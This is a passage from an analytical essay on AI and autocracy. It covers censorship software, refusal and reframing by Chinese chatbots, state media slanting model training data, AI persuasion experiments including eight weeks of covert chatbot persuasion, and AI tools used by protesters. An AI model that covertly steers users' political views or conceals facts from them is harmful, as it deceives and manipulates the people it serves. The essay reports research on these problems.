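With two independent screens, about half the people on the list are real opponents, and many police forces would be happy with that. But this works only if the second screen makes different mistakes from the first. Harari recounts that in October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted "Good morning!" on Facebook beside a picture of a bulldozer. Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him before they discovered the error. An Arabic speaker could have cleared him in seconds, but a second program that read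 the same translation would probably have agreed with the first.

Human checks like this take time. If each of the 10,098 flagged people takes an officer one day, 40 officers can check the list in a year of 250 working days. If the system produces a new list of that size every week, keeping up would take about 2,100 officers. AI that could read a person's whole file and reject obvious mistakes would reduce this work, though it might repeat the errors of the screening system it was checking.

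The calibration dilemma restrains autocrats less when they are willing to punish more innocent people. A government that needs the goodwill of the middle class may find 9,999 wrongful detentions intolerable, but one that is prepared to detain people for their ethnicity or religion, as China has done with Uyghurs in Xinjiang, may not consider them a serious problem.

The assumption of 99 per cent accuracy is generous, and the regime would struggle to check it. Engineers can measure a face-recognition system's accuracy by testing it on photographs of people whose names they know, but nobody has a reliable list of secret opponents for testing a system that predicts disloyalty. The police may also count a confession as proof that the system was right, even if they forced an innocent person to confess.

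Rulers have to watch their allies as well as the public. *Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026) states that managing threats from elites requires credible information about what they want and intend. The base-rate problem is milder here. If 10 of 1,000 senior officials were plotting, the same screen would flag about 10 plotters and 10 loyal officials. But it would have few past plots to learn from, and senior officials are well placed to find out what it looks for.

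### Counting the discontented

A ruler who only wants to know how many people are unhappy does not have to identify them, so false alarms matter much less. If 300,000 people in the same city are unhappy, the screen flags 297,000 of them and wrongly flags 7,000 others. The total of 304,000 is slightly too high, and a statistician who knows the error rates can correct it.

Preference falsification distorts such a count more, because people who hide their discontent all lower it. If half of the discontented write exactly like contented people, the screen flags only about 157,000. Reading ten times as many posts would not reveal the error, just as more Weibo posts barely improved Yang's model.

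Even an accurate count of people's private opinions might not predict a revolt, because one slightly braver person can be enough to start the chain reaction Kuran describes. To predict one, a ruler would have to know how each person would react to seeing others protest, and people may not know that about themselves.

Citizens also change their behaviour once they learn what the system looks for. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the police watch for certain words, people invent others, and when the police track phones, people leave them at home. Engineers then have to retrain the model on the new behaviour, and people adapt again. Law argues that this is one reason Chinese platforms still employ human censors, who decide ambiguous cases after software has done a first scan.

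But the government still has a chance against people who evade surveillance. Code words help protesters only if many people understand them, and by then the censors can usually learn them too. A message obscure enough to escape the police may not reach the strangers whom a protest needs. Leaving a phone at home every time may itself look suspicious.

### The Health Code

China's Health Code, a phone-based system, used automated thresholds to control people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. With help from Alibaba and other large platforms, the authorities rated each person's infection risk green, yellow or red. The colour could determine whether someone was allowed to travel, enter a public space or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the system sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. They cite a March 2020 news report that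 blamed errors in phone location data.

In 2022, after a corruption scandal at rural banks in Henan province, depositors tried to travel there to protest and get their money back. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' health codes red to stop them. Depositors still protested in July over their frozen accounts, and the demonstration ended in violence. Anyone in Beijing who relied on the codes would have seen a health risk in Henan instead of a banking scandal. A better algorithm could not have prevented this false signal, because the officials overrode the system on purpose.

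Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that grievances like these built up until the government had to give way. In October 2022 banners against the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge, and the blank-paper protests followed in November. They call the abrupt end of the zero-Covid policy in December an example of "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until it provokes a backlash and then suddenly loosens it. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* also notes that the anti-lockdown movement grew over months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance.

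The Henan case is good evidence that officials will misuse an automated system when it suits them. The end of zero-Covid is weaker evidence that AI misled China's leaders. They may have known how unhappy people were and kept the policy anyway, because they feared mass deaths or did not want to admit a mistake. Lockdowns enforced by guards checking paper passes would have angered people too. And the Health Code measured the risk of infection, so we can learn little from its failures about how well AI can measure opinion.

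### Private messages and automated interviews

Large language models could weaken some of these limits. A 2021 paper, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, warned that they could learn to identify political dissent from only a few examples. Training a model on much of the world's uncensored internet in effect gives it the foreign data that improved Yang's censorship software. The model can also use context, so a simple change of wording should be less likely to get past it than past a list of banned words.

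Chinese organisations have shown interest in using language models this way. TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset for training such a model to censor. Xiao Qiang, a censorship researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, examined it and called it "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates want to use these models for repression. OpenAI also said it had caught several Chinese entities using language models to track anti-government posts. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes the aim as continuous monitoring of far more online content than older systems could handle. None of these reports shows that any ruler ended up better informed.

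In *AI-tocracy: How Automated Censorship Works in China*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A profile built from years of messages might reveal a change of mood that no single message would show.

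Software already censors private messages. In September 2025, microphones at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a WeChat user then sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, which never arrived. Another user tested the same phrase and found that the app blocked it automatically. Blocking a phrase is much easier than judging what someone thinks of the government, but it shows that the operator can inspect messages between two people.

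People are usually more honest with friends than in public, so private messages could give a ruler better data than Weibo posts. But people stay honest only while they believe nobody else is reading. Every blocked joke or arrest over a private message warns others to be careful. A ruler who wanted accurate information would have to read the messages without blocking them or punishing the writers, and his police might resist that.

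Language models could also interview millions of citizens, ask follow-up questions and summarise the answers for the leadership without going through local officials. That would remove one source of falsified reports. But citizens who suspect that the government can trace their answers have the same reason to lie to a machine as to an official. Collecting answers anonymously might reassure them, but only if they believed the answers really were anonymous.

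The model that summarises the answers may itself be biased. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike, a government-backed Chinese encyclopedia, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China bans, has 1.3 million. ChatGPT praised Mao Zedong more when Yang asked about him in Chinese than in English. A model that learned mainly from government-approved texts might tell the ruler that angry citizens are a misled minority, just as many officials would.

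Nobody has published a test of whether a language model can estimate hidden discontent in an autocracy better than secret polls or informers can. According to a passage quoted in Programmable Mutter, Farrell's newsletter, there is "much less research on these topics than their importance warrants". Such a test would need an independent measure of what people really think, and the regimes that most want the answer have made that very hard to get.

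## Can governments use AI to control what people read and believe?

A government that cannot measure opinion reliably can still try to shape it. AI offers three ways to do this. Software can delete what people write, replacing human censors. State-approved chatbots can replace search engines and encyclopedias, and give the answers the state prefers. Language models can write propaganda in place of paid writers and campaigners.

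### Deleting posts

In the early years of China's internet, government agencies and technology firms employed people to read posts and delete the politically troublesome ones. By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, too many for human reviewers to follow. In an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Law describes how WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, China's version of TikTok, adopted software that scans text, photos and videos as users post them. The software can block a message before anyone reads it, whereas human reviewers mostly deleted posts already spreading. People still decide the doubtful cases.

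Censorship software struggles with new kinds of dissent, as Eddie Yang's experiment suggested. Discussion of Xi and Putin's conversation about living to 150 rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it, and the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022 had no words for the software to recognise. Law adds that unrest gives human reviewers more to read.

It is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That sum covers public security in general, not just censorship. Companies also bear much of the cost. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that Chinese platforms have to monitor and remove content themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China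 (CAC), the internet regulator, supervises them and can fine them or shut them down.

### Approving chatbots before launch

China regulates AI in the same way. Its rules on "deep synthesis", or AI-generated media, require companies to label what their systems generate and to file their algorithms with the CAC, according to *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026). The filing must describe how the company monitors security and how it will respond to an emergency.

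The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, go further. According to Pan and Xu, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. They must use lawful training data, screen their models' output, and retrain models that produce illegal content. Any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm before it opens to the public.

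By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered in China, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also checks services after launch. During a campaign between April and July 2025, it reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content. This kind of control is efficient because the state can inspect hundreds of services instead of billions of posts.

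But developers can't fully predict what a language model will write, so they add filters around it. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions, in English and in both Chinese scripts, to five services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They intercepted the traffic between their own computers and the services to see where the blocking happened. Filters separate from the models blocked some questions on arrival, and others when the chatbot searched the web or wrote its answer. Most services blocked the same questions every time, but they blocked answers much less consistently. Some services had already sent a nearly complete answer to the user's computer before the filter blocked it.

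### What Chinese models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics and repeated each one in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

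Weaker technology cannot explain the whole difference, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM released before the Interim Measures took effect, which may be why it refused so rarely, though its university origins could also explain this. They stress that their comparison does not prove the regulations caused the refusals.

Newer Chinese models still refuse. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared how often four of them explicitly refused English prompts about China and about foreign countries:

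| Model | Refused on China | Refused on foreign countries |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 98.6% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek | 90.3% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 70.8% | 12.5% |

Doubao seems to avoid political topics in general, but the other three answered most prompts about foreign countries. The prompts differ from Pan and Xu's, so the higher figures do not show that censorship has grown.

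When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) examined 21,708 responses from models that interpret images, looking for subtler behaviour such as giving a sensitive subject a harmless label. Users can't easily notice this behaviour, and researchers who search for phrases like "I cannot" will miss it. Pan and Xu point out that people who already know about a forbidden subject lose little when a chatbot conceals it. People who ask out of curiosity or need basic facts lose the most.

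### State media in foreign chatbots

Governments can also influence chatbots that they do not regulate. Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, so a state that fills the web with its own text can affect what they learn. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested this in six studies, five on China and the last on 37 other countries.

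Researchers searched for Chinese state text in CulturaX, a public collection of training data. They compared its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. Based on shared five-word sequences, 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before it reached the collection.

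OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether the companies' models had memorized state media phrases. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had been trained on such text, but it doesn't show that the text changed the opinions they express.

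The third study tests cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. Almost 80 per cent of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to China's government than the original model's answer. The other texts had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered "China is a democratic country".

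Because the researchers chose the training texts themselves, they can conclude that the scripted news caused the change in this model. Their experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. They used a small model and trained it on the state articles last, and the last texts in training tend to influence a model most.

The effect on Llama was strongest in Chinese, so the fourth study compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants judged pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, translated to hide the original language. They rated the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time, against 52.8 per cent for questions about other subjects. When an AI model did the judging, the figure ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found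 the same pattern with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

These two studies show that the language of the question changes the answer, but not why. People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China, whatever the state publishes. Some evidence points towards state media, because asking in Chinese also made some models more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but not consistently to Britain or the United States.

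For the last study, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each have at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their main language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the local language tilted answers in its government's favour. The result held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. This is still a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. No single study proves that state media slants commercial chatbots, but together the studies make it the most likely explanation.

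The original tests used models from 2023 and 2024. The companion website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, repeats the main audits with current models. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases, partly because larger models memorise more of their training data in general. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a separate study with a different method, also found signs of bias in every model it tested.

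This influence costs a government almost nothing, since it publishes the text anyway. State outlets rarely charge readers, while many independent newspapers have put their articles behind paywalls or sued to keep AI companies from using them. But the government has little control over the result. It can tilt an American chatbot's answers but cannot stop it from discussing a massacre, as it can with a Chinese chatbot.

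### Writing propaganda

Governments can also use chatbots to write propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would help with influence operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of requests involving benign claims but only 18 per cent of those involving criticism of China, even though the critical claims came from mainstream reporting and human rights documents. A dissident who relies on such a model to criticise China will therefore get much less help than someone writing about an uncontroversial subject.

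The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that conversation is more effective than written messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assigned 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

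In an average version of the experiment, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved it by about 7, and a conversation with the same model by about 10. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original change remained. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, though this often made the claims less accurate. When the researchers told the newest version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

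A government also doesn't need the most advanced AI to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues added a second program that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a much larger commercial model.

AI can also be more persuasive than the people a government might otherwise hire. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), AI changed opinions by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers who earned £140 an hour. It also beat champion debaters, even after they had practised against it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a human. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. But among people the researchers contacted again five to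 ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with AI raised the share of participants who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points in the larger of two experiments. The increase came mainly from people who already supported the cause. If that holds elsewhere, a regime could use AI more easily to mobilise supporters than to win over critics. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and the result may not apply to riskier actions.

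### When the state controls the chatbot

All these experiments paid people to discuss politics, but a government that controls a popular chatbot would have to influence people who came to it for recipes or homework. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came closest to testing this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a neutral chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

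Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on the ballot, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw the policy mentioned, although the researchers had added features to steer people towards economics. People with more exposure were no more persuaded than those with less. Participants also noticed the slant and were less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

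An American company that slants its chatbot risks losing customers to a rival. Competition hardly restrains the Chinese state in this way, because users who switch chatbots will usually find that the new one follows the same rules. The state could also require people to use a chatbot at school or work, and make it bring up politics more often. But people may trust a chatbot less if they know the government controls it, and none of these experiments took place in an autocracy.

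The experiments also compared persuasive chatbots with neutral ones, so they could not measure the effect of leaving information out. In Guriev and Treisman's model, a dictator survives by keeping bad news from the public and does not have to win a debate. A chatbot that never mentions a banking scandal or a massacre may therefore protect him better than one that praises him.

Even a one-point change could decide a close election in a weak democracy or an electoral autocracy, but it would matter little in a closed autocracy.

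### Can uncensored models break the monopoly?

A language model contains a compressed version of much of the internet, including pages that a government has blocked. People can copy an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company can filter the answers. Many small models run on a laptop. If enough people used open-weight models, a government would find it much harder to keep facts from the public.

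Foreign models still answer Chinese readers differently from Chinese models, despite the slant that Waight and colleagues found. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, and its answers were less favourable to China than DeepSeek-R1's on 99 per cent of the prompts in Waight and colleagues' comparison. There is also some demand for such answers. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, but a public collection of ChatGPT conversations contains many political questions in Chinese. In a sample of these, half the users wanted text for school essays or work, and 30 per cent were looking for information or opinions. Some of these users probably live outside mainland China, so the sample does not show how many people get past the block.

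Most people in China use domestic services. Ablove and colleagues cite more than 600 million users across 188 approved providers in 2024. People can reach foreign services through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting to. But speakers at a National Endowment for Democracy event said the authorities tolerate VPNs until politically sensitive moments and then cut them off. The endowment is an American foundation that supports democracy abroad. The speakers also said the state can see what people do on many VPNs.

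Running a Chinese open-weight model outside China removes some of the censorship. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The model's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy on Amazon's servers did not. Part of the explanation may be that copying a model does not copy the filters around it.

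Censorship that a model learned in training is harder to remove. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that some refusals remain even in versions that developers have tried to "decensor". The results may conflict because the researchers used different versions and questions.

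American models can also reproduce foreign restrictions on political speech by refusing to write criticism. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions, asked ten American and Chinese models to write political criticism. Although the testers were in Australia, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech, compared with 14 per cent for freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five protest flyers against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests, so someone with access to several foreign models can usually find one that will help.

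## Can AI help citizens hold rulers to account or remove them?

AI could help people check or replace their rulers in several ways. Some chatbots will write a protest flyer. AI can also explain or translate a law for someone who can't afford a lawyer, search public accounts for signs of theft, and present the news on video so that journalists don't have to show their faces. It might also help people with the same grievance find one another and agree on what to demand.

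### Advice, translation and exposure

In June 2024 young Kenyans protested against a finance bill that would have raised taxes. Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) describes Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot that answered questions such as how a higher sales tax would affect fuel prices, and supplied MPs' contact details. Another chatbot, Corrupt Politicians GPT, gathered court filings, audit reports and news stories about any official a user named. Activists also used ChatGPT to turn legal language into short questions and answers for WhatsApp, and volunteers explained the bill on video in several of Kenya's 68 languages. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reports that, during the protests, the government raised concerns about the risks of AI.

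President William Ruto shelved a tax rise worth about $2.7 billion after unrest in which more than 50 people died. AI probably contributed only a little to this outcome. In an analysis of 25 million posts about the protests, almost 90 per cent were retweets, so the message spread mainly because people passed it on.

A chatbot may also teach people little they could not have found themselves. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes an experiment with around 3,000 participants. People who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true claims from false ones, but people who used an ordinary internet search improved about as much. AI may help more when people want to understand a 300-page bill, or when little has been written about politics in their language.

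Exposing corruption depends on having records to search. Page gives the example of Rosie, a program that Brazilian activists launched in 2016 to find suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Rosie works because Brazil publishes the claims. An autocrat can keep such records secret, and then activists need a leak before AI can help them.

After Venezuela's disputed presidential election of July 2024, when the authorities were arresting reporters, a group of independent news outlets began publishing videos with two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chama, to protect their journalists. The presenters concealed the faces and voices of the people behind the reports, but the police could still trace reporters' phone calls and meetings with sources.

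People who make or use such tools can also become targets. Kenyan authorities charged Rose Njeri, a software engineer, under a cybercrime law after she built a tool that emailed objections to parliament's finance committee. According to Global Voices, abductors tortured a student, Billy Mwangi, over an AI-generated satire of President William Ruto. Government supporters also used AI to fake pictures of protesters carrying foreign flags.

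### Promises that depend on other people

Software could help people act together, as in Dafoe's example of a voter who would back a third party if 40 per cent of the others agreed to. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Candidate C is the favourite of 420 voters, B of 300 and A of 280. But 300 of C's supporters think C can't win, so they vote for A to keep B out. A wins with 580 votes and C gets only 120, so C appears to have had no chance. Economists call this a coordination problem, because C would win if all 300 switched to C, but none of them gains by switching alone.

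Now suppose each of C's supporters can sign a pledge to vote for C if at least 40 per cent of the other voters promise the same. If all 420 sign, each of them has promises from 419 of the other 999 voters, or 41.9 per cent, so the condition is met and C wins. If only 390 sign, the condition fails and they all vote as they would have anyway, so nobody has to take the risk of going first.

Pledges could also start a protest that would otherwise not happen. In Kuran's group of ten, only one person protests because the other nine are waiting to see more people in the street. A register of pledges instead starts with all ten names and repeatedly removes anyone who needs more fellow protesters than the list contains, until no more names come off. The most cautious person needs nine others, and the list has nine others, so no one is removed and all ten protest.

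Before pledges are counted, AI could help find people who have complained about the same thing and turn their vague wishes into conditions that a program can compare. The counting itself doesn't require AI. But AI also makes it easy to sign up thousands of fake people, and because the ballot is secret, no one can check whether the real signatories kept their word.

In an autocracy, the register would list the government's opponents and show the police whom to arrest first. If they arrest the person who would have protested alone, the most cautious of the remaining nine has only eight companions instead of nine and drops out. The next most cautious then drops out, and so on until nobody is left. If the police arrest the most cautious person instead, the other nine still protest. Without the register, the police would have to guess whom to arrest first. Signatories could also suffer for years,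 like the Venezuelans who lost income after they appeared on Hugo Chávez's list.

Cryptography might help by counting pledges to protest while keeping the names secret until enough people have signed. But the register's operators have to verify that each signature belongs to one real person, usually by checking an identity document. The police could also sign up and learn the names when everyone else does. Or they could add enough false pledges to trigger the protest when only a few dozen real people have signed.

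### The students who did not look

All these tools depend on people wanting to know more or do more about politics. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this in a field experiment with 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave randomly chosen students 18 months of free software for getting round China's internet censorship. Some of these students also received four months of encouragement to read Western news, first through newsletters that introduced foreign websites and then through news quizzes that paid small rewards. Chen and Yang tracked which foreign websites the students with the software visited, and surveyed all the students repeatedly. A summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, dates the experiment to 2015–2017 and gives the number of students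 as about 1,400.

Free access alone changed little. Nearly half the students never used the software, and fewer than 5 per cent of those without encouragement used it to read foreign news. With encouragement, the average time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. Students kept reading after the rewards stopped, and about 23 per cent of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access when the experiment ended. Chen and Yang concluded that the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that fear had probably not been holding them back.

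The students who read it came to know more about events that Chinese media censor, expect slower economic growth and trust the government less. They were also more likely to plan to study abroad, but no more likely to plan to protest.

Students did not spread the news much either. A student whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a censored event was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang put these figures into a simple model of the whole student population. In the model, censorship survived even when many more students got free access, because so few would look for sensitive news. It failed when every student also got the encouragement. They assumed that the government would not react, but it surely would if millions of students were being encouraged to read foreign news through quizzes on *The New York Times*.

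The students were young, educated and living in the capital, so the result may not hold for other people. Still, it suggests that an uncensored chatbot would do little by itself to break a government's control of information, because users would have to think to ask about what is censored. "We need to tell people where to look," David Yang told the American Economic Association. AI could write the newsletters and quizzes cheaply, but someone would still have to get them past the censors.

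### Drafting a common position

People who do want political change often disagree about what it should be. In Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere trained an AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine", to help small groups find a position they share. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes how it works:

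1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. The system counts these predicted rankings as if they were ballots in an election, and shows the group the winning drafts.
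5. The members vote on the drafts and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set.

The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The groups were also less divided afterwards. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were representative of the British population. The preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Speed may matter more, since the machine needed seconds and a human mediator needed several minutes.

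This doesn't yet amount to mass deliberation. A machine can summarise thousands of opinions, but, as *Habermolt* (2026) points out, people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites critics who argue that a system built to find agreement may interfere with people reasoning freely with one another. The virtual assembly also had no power to make anyone act on its statements. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that AI could allow structured discussion among tens of thousands of people, but that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern it.

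An autocrat could run the same system, choose the questions and keep everyone's written opinions. As with automated interviews, people would then have reason to lie, and the system would find common ground among opinions they didn't actually hold.

### Hungary, Nepal and Bangladesh

Feldstein and Joshi describe AI as a tool of repression, then write that the same technologies help citizens hold governments to account, citing Hungary, Nepal and Bangladesh. But in Nepal and Bangladesh they credit smartphones and social media, not AI. In Hungary, the government's side was the main user of AI.

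On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's parliament, ending 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz. *Why State-Sponsored Disinformation Can Fail*, a study by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, found that Fidesz and its allies published the overwhelming majority of the campaign's AI-generated content. Fidesz was warning voters that Tisza would drag Hungary into the war in Ukraine, and one realistic video showed a girl waiting for her father to come home from a war, then soldiers capturing and executing him.

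*Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,000 Hungarians in March. Seventy-three per cent said they had encountered such content on social media, and 90 per cent considered its use in politics entirely unacceptable. The survey doesn't prove that the videos failed, because a video can frighten people who disapprove of it. But Fidesz lost the election, and Political Capital cites polls in which the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026.

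Magyar relied on livestreams, longer videos and replies to comments. In the two months to mid-March, his 50 most popular Facebook posts drew 4.8 million interactions, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. He also benefited when Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union in autumn 2025. Until then, Fidesz and its allies had paid for 87 per cent of political advertising on the two companies' platforms in Hungary.

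*How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* (Ésik, 2026) gives more weight to Magyar's campaign in the countryside, where opponents of Fidesz had kept their views to themselves. When Tisza signs appeared in the windows of ordinary homes, people realised that their neighbours felt as they did. Preference falsification broke down much as Kuran described. High inflation and corruption scandals had also given people reasons to want a change. Orbán's camp trusted friendly polls and ridiculed the independent ones that correctly showed Tisza ahead.

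In Nepal, which already chose its governments in competitive elections, the uprising began after the government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025. Young people were already angry about videos of politicians' children showing off their wealth. They got round the block with VPNs and organised on Discord, a chat app. Green European Journal's *Online Against an Offline State* traces the uprising through the messages on their Discord server. Police killed 19 people on 8 September. That day, Nepalis made 48,721 downloads of Bitchat, an app that passes messages between nearby phones by Bluetooth. Prime Minister KP Sharma Oli resigned the next day.

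AFP's *From Discord to Bitchat, tech at the heart of Nepal protests* (2025) quotes a Nepali journalist as saying that technology played "an almost decisive role" in the protests. Very little of that technology was AI. The Discord messages include one AI-generated picture of a flag. TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which is a form of AI, spread videos of politicians' children, but the company's automated systems also removed 2.82 million videos in Nepal in the quarter of the protests.

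In Bangladesh, the state responded much more harshly to students protesting against job quotas in July 2024. Digitally Right and OONI's *The Longest Silence* documents internet disruptions on 20 of the 22 days before Sheikh Hasina's government fell on 5 August. The state could do this easily because all international traffic passes through a few gateways. As many as 1,400 people died. Manzur-al-Matin, a lawyer and television host, told The Daily Star that people depended on social media because television was not reporting the deaths. Hossain's *Digital Repression and Online Resistance* (2026), which draws on a survey of 398 people and interviews with five more, calls new media a catalyst for the uprising. A survey taken after an uprising has succeeded can't show whether it would have happened without social media, and neither account attributes a role to AI.

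### Do citizens have to succeed only once?

Bangladesh and Nepal seem to support the hopeful argument that citizens can remove a ruler even when the state controls the networks, the police and the data, because they can keep trying and need to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, 20 attempts would give citizens a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

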